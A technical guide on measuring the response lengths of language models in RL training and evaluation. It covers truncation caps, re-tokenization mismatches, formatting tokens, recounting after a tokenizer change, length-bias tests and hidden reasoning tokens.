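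The cap also affects what the model learns. In *DLER* (2025), which uses truncation as a length penalty, one run settled near 2,000 tokens under a 4,000-token cap. The paper attributes this to training on too many prompts that the model could already solve. In *On the Token Value Inequality in Efficient Reasoning* (2026), response length in one run swung widely, then stuck at the 4,096-token cap after about 200 steps. From then on, the length curve doesn't show how long the responses would have been without the cap.

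Truncation hides the longest responses, which can reverse the apparent direction of a change in length. In a hypothetical example, a model writes 100 responses at each checkpoint under a 4,096-token cap. At an early checkpoint, 80 responses are 2,000 tokens long and 20 are 4,000. At a later one, the 20 long responses would each reach 6,000 tokens, but the software stops them at 4,096.

| | Early | Late | Change |
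|---|---|---|---|
| Average without a cap | 2,400 | 2,800 | +17% |
| Average of all responses under the cap | 2,400 | 2,419 | +1% |
| Average of finished responses | 2,400 | 2,000 | −17% |
| Share truncated | 0% | 20% | +20 points |

The median of all responses is more robust, because the cap doesn't change it as long as fewer than half of the responses are truncated. But the median here is 2,000 tokens at both checkpoints, so it doesn't reflect the growth of the longest responses.

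The share of responses truncated can differ greatly between checkpoints. In *Expanding Reasoning Potential in Foundation Model by Learning Diverse Chains of Thought* (2025), truncation on AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, fell from 71% after supervised fine-tuning (training on example responses) to 2% after reinforcement learning for models trained on one dataset, and from 82% to 45% for models trained on another. Truncation can also rise quickly, reaching 52.9% by step 54 under a length reward described in *Surrogate Signals from Format and Length* (2025).

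If a share *p* of responses is truncated, then

average of all responses = *p* × cap + (1 − *p*) × average of finished responses.

The average length of finished responses can be calculated from the overall average, the truncation rate and the token cap. *GlyphBench* (2026) compares a base model with a version trained by reinforcement learning, using a cap of 32,000 tokens. Truncation fell from 22.55% to 6.54%, and the average response fell from about 12,100 tokens to 7,700. Counting each truncated response as 32,000 tokens, finished responses averaged about 6,300 tokens before training and 6,000 after. Almost all of the decrease therefore comes from fewer responses reaching the cap. The two groups of finished responses may answer different problems, however, so their averages may not be directly comparable.

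Researchers can also test whether a conclusion depends on the token limit. *Inherited, Not Invented* (2026) examines how often reasoning models write words such as "wait". About half of one model's responses reached the 3,072-token limit, so the researchers measured the model under three limits. Even at 8,192 tokens, about a fifth of its responses were truncated. They reported the main result both for finished responses alone and for all responses. Either way, reinforcement learning reduced the rate of "wait" per thousand tokens by more than 99.9%, which is far too much for truncation or a change in characters per token to explain.

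*PAEC* (2026) instead reports the share of responses cut off at its 3,072-token cap throughout training. That share started at about a tenth and soon fell to a low level, so the paper reasonably concludes that uncontrolled growth in length is unlikely to explain the model's improvement.

### When the same text has two token counts

A tokenizer always encodes a given string the same way, but a model can generate that string as different sequences of tokens. In an example from LMSYS's *No Token Left Behind* (2026), the model generates "Hel" and "lo" as two tokens, while the tokenizer encodes "Hello" as one. Encoding the saved text can therefore give a different token count from the number of tokens the model generated.

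Chatzi, Corvelo Benz and colleagues (2025), in *Tokenization Multiplicity Leads to Arbitrary Price Variation in LLM-as-a-service*, gave models each prompt 100 times and looked for identical outputs with different token counts. A Qwen model produced the same German sentence once with 26 tokens and once with 28. When a German output had more than one token count, the highest was up to 15% above the lowest. These differences may not average out in a long response, because a model that splits a word unusually tends to split it the same way each time.

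Dong and Qin (2026), in *How Far Does Lossless Re-tokenization Move an RLVR Update?*, measured the mismatch in reinforcement learning. They sampled 2,048 responses from each of four models in three settings, one with addition problems and two with grade-school mathematics, then decoded the responses to text and re-encoded them. Re-encoding changed the tokens in 5.2% of responses in the worst setting, and changed at most 0.08% of all tokens in any setting.

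Of the 274 stretches of text whose tokens changed on re-encoding, 201 ended up with fewer tokens, 65 with the same number and eight with more. The re-encoded count is usually slightly lower, but the effect on average length is negligible for this kind of text. The effect may be larger in other languages. Chatzi and colleagues found that for at least 7% of prompts in Turkish and Swahili, an OpenAI model produced identical outputs with different token counts.

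The mismatch could matter more for training than for measurement. Reinforcement learning changes the probabilities of particular tokens, so a trainer that re-encodes saved text may update tokens the model never generated. vLLM is widely used software for running language models, and its *No More Retokenization Drift* warns that re-encoding can make training unstable.

Dong and Qin tested how sensitive training is to token mismatches by splitting about one token in 25. This moved the update 0.56 times as far as replacing the whole batch of eight responses would have, but the splitting changed about 50 times as many tokens as re-encoding did in their worst setting. They also compared 18 pairs of training runs, in which one run kept the original tokens and the other had one token in ten split. The run with the original tokens finished ahead in 14 pairs, and its average advantage was 1.6 percentage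 points, with a 95% interval from −1.2 to 3.8. There is little evidence that the much smaller mismatches from ordinary re-encoding reduce accuracy.

Software that changes the text itself is a bigger problem for length measurement. This is common when a model acts as an agent, because the software parses each tool call and later writes it out again for the next turn. In an example from LMSYS, rewriting a 40-character tool call adds four spaces that the model didn't write, making the call 10% longer. The default chat templates for Qwen3 and Kimi K2, which turn a list of messages into a single text, also delete any reasoning before the latest user message. A count taken from the rebuilt conversation would leave that reasoning out.

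Dong and Qin constructed cases of this kind. Reapplying a chat template preserved the text in only two of six, and rewriting a tool call preserved it in none of nine. Hugging Face's *Agentic RL* (2026) describes the symptoms as occasional jumps in the training loss and, eventually, a crash. NVIDIA's documentation lists re-encoding first among three causes of differences between the probabilities calculated in training and in generation.

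The usual solution is to save the numerical IDs of the tokens the model generated. vLLM has been able to return them with the text since version 0.10.2. Miles, the training framework LMSYS describes, keeps the IDs from every turn and encodes only new messages. It also rebuilds the conversation and compares the decoded text, which detects missing passages but ignores harmless differences in how the same text is split, such as "Hel" and "lo" instead of "Hello".

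### What to include in a count

Two developers can get different token counts for the same response because they treat formatting tokens differently. LMSYS notes that Qwen3 models stop after a special token that ends the message, while the chat template adds a line break after it. GLM-4.7 can end its turn with the special token that introduces the next speaker. Including or excluding these tokens changes the count by one or two per turn, which hardly matters in a long essay but does matter in a test with one-word answers or when an agent writes 40 short commands.

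Prompts also contain formatting. In an example from OpenAI's guide, the same six messages take 129 tokens with GPT-4 and 124 with GPT-4o. The guide's method adds 25 tokens for formatting in both cases, so the whole difference comes from the tokenizers. The guide warns that this method gives only an estimate and that the details may change between models.

A measure of response length should exclude anything the model did not write, such as prompts, tool results and text added by the template. Some standard training metrics include this text. For example, "num_tokens" in version 0.22.1 of the training library TRL counts tokens in both prompts and responses, according to Hugging Face's *GRPO Trainer*.

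Reasoning and the final answer need separate counts because their lengths can change in different ways. *Beyond Token Length* (2025) examined ShorterBetter, a training method that rewards short responses. A 7-billion-parameter model's output was still getting shorter after 600 steps, and eventually its reasoning section was empty. Its performance had levelled off within the first 200 steps and then declined. If only the total length were measured, this model would look the same as one that had merely stopped padding its answers.

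One token can contain both the end of the reasoning and the start of the answer, so splitting a response between them takes some care. *Reinforcing General Reasoning without Verifiers* (2025) ends the reasoning just before the closing bracket of the tag that introduces the answer, because that bracket may combine with different characters depending on what comes next. If the developer encodes the two parts separately, their token counts may not add up to the count for the whole response, but their character counts always will.

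### A procedure for logging and reporting

These steps keep length measurements comparable within a run and between runs.

1. Store the raw text of each response before other software parses or reformats it, along with the token IDs if they are available. Record the prompt, the token cap, whether the response finished, and the versions of the model, tokenizer and chat template. Anyone can then recount the responses in another unit later.
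2. Log characters, native tokens and tokens under a reference tokenizer for every response. Characters measure the amount of text, native tokens determine when a response reaches the cap, and reference tokens allow comparison with results from other base models. Plot characters per native token as well, because a change in that curve reveals drift.
3. Fix the version of the reference tokenizer and record its exact name. "OpenAI's tokenizer" is ambiguous because GPT-4 uses one called cl100k_base and GPT-4o uses o200k_base. Record whether the count includes special tokens.
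4. Count the reasoning, the final answer and any tool calls separately.
5. Report the cap and the share of responses truncated, and give average length both for all responses and for finished ones.
6. Compare checkpoints on the same prompts. In *DLER*, responses to prompts that the model always solved were much shorter than responses to prompts it never solved. A training batch with more easy prompts can therefore lower the average even if the model has not changed.

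The training libraries TRL and Swift already log some of the necessary length data. TRL logs the average, minimum and maximum length of all responses and of finished ones, along with the share truncated. Swift logs the share truncated and the same three length figures for all responses. TRL's standard metrics do not include a character count, but one is easy to add.

TRL gives a developer's reward function both the text and the token IDs of each response. In an example from Hugging Face, the completion " in the sky." has four tokens and 12 characters, including the spaces. TRL also logs the average of every reward function. A developer could therefore track length in characters by adding a reward function that returns the character count, with a weight of zero so that it doesn't affect training.

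### Recounting after a tokenizer change

When a new base model has a new tokenizer, its curves of response length in tokens can't be compared with those from earlier runs. If the developer has stored the old responses, they can recount them with the new tokenizer to put both runs in the same unit. They should recount each type of text separately, because a tokenizer change affects some types much more than others.

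In a constructed example, the average response in the old run contains 1,350 characters of prose and 600 of mathematics.

| Text | Characters | Old tokens | New tokens | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prose | 1,350 | 300 | 375 | 1.25 |
| Mathematics | 600 | 200 | 210 | 1.05 |
| Total | 1,950 | 500 | 585 | 1.17 |

Suppose responses in the new run average 640 tokens. That looks like a 28% increase over the original 500, but it is a 9% increase over the recounted 585. If the developer had measured the ratio only on prose and multiplied 500 by 1.25, the increase would appear to be 2%.

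The remaining 9% could still come from a change in the mix of text, such as more mathematics and less prose. Comparing character counts would show whether it does. Recounting also cannot show what the old model would have written if its developer had trained it with the new tokenizer, because the tokenizer influences what a model learns.

Images need to be compared separately from text. Willison found that a large screenshot took 3.01 times as many tokens with Claude Opus 4.7 as with Opus 4.6, but the newer model accepts images at a higher resolution. A small image took 314 tokens with Opus 4.7 and 310 with Opus 4.6. Including the large screenshot in a recount of mixed documents would make the change in the text tokenizer look much bigger than it was.

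### Repeating length-bias tests in two units

A developer who tests a judge or reward model for length bias should run the analysis twice, once with length measured in characters and once in reference tokens. The second analysis reuses the same verdicts, so it takes almost no extra work.

If the results in characters and tokens have different signs, the test has not established the direction of the bias. In a constructed example, a judge's scores rise by 0.06 for each standard deviation of length in characters but fall by 0.05 for each standard deviation in tokens, and both effects are much larger than their margins of error. The judge may give higher scores to long explanations and lower scores to answers full of calculations, which take many tokens for their length. Reporting only one result would hide this, so the developer should report both and look for the cause, for example by adding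 the share of digits to the regression or by padding responses without changing their content.

A change of sign means less when both estimates are close to zero relative to their margins of error, because the test then shows no clear length effect in either unit.

If the units agree, the choice of unit is unlikely to explain the result, but this does not prove that the judge is biased, since longer answers may be better.

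### When the provider reports only token counts

Model APIs often return less information than this procedure requires. According to Microsoft's documentation for Agent Lightning, a training framework, OpenAI's public API reports token usage but does not return token IDs. An evaluator can still save the visible text and count its characters and reference tokens.

Hidden reasoning is harder to deal with because the provider may return only a summary of it. In an example from *Predictive Auditing of Hidden Tokens in LLM APIs via Reasoning Length Estimation* (2025), an OpenAI model used 2,624 reasoning tokens on one request, far more than on the answer. The total token count for a response like this mostly measures text the evaluator cannot see. The reasoning count should therefore appear separately, labelled as native tokens with the exact model version and date.

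The evaluator can sometimes still tell whether the amount of text rose or fell, using the same check as for two models' token counts. Suppose reported reasoning tokens rise by 50% and the evaluator is confident that the text takes at most 25% more tokens per character than before. The reasoning then contains at least 20% more characters, because 1.50 / 1.25 = 1.20. If tokens had risen by only 15%, the evaluator could not tell whether the reasoning became longer or shorter.

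The 25% limit has to allow for changes in both the tokenizer and the text. If the provider offers a counting service, as Anthropic does, an evaluator can measure the tokenizer's effect on visible prose, code and mathematics. Applying that measurement to hidden reasoning assumes the reasoning resembles one of those types of text. Small differences between the service's count and the billed count are normal, because the service encodes the finished text while the bill may reflect the tokens the model generated.

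### What the procedure costs

Text takes little space compared with the other files that training produces. In a hypothetical run with 1,000 steps, 1,024 responses per step and 8,000 characters per response, the English text takes about 8 gigabytes uncompressed. The token IDs, at four bytes each, take about another 8 gigabytes. Counting characters takes almost no computing time, and running a second tokenizer takes far less than generating the responses with a language model.

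The larger burdens are staff time and data handling. Someone has to separate reasoning from answers, sort archived text by type and keep old tokenizer versions working. Stored responses may contain private information from users' prompts, so the developer may have to restrict access or delete them after a set period. Logging several lengths also makes it easier to report only the most flattering one. A developer can prevent this by choosing the main unit before the run starts.

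Logging native tokens alone is enough for estimating computing costs or checking whether responses are about to reach the cap. It may also be enough for a quick comparison of two short runs with the same model and prompts, if the difference in length is large. For any claim that a model became more or less wordy, the character count and the share of responses truncated are worth adding, even if the developer skips other measures. Raw text is the next priority, because the developer can use it to calculate every other visible length later, whereas token counts alone aren't enough to recover the number of characters.
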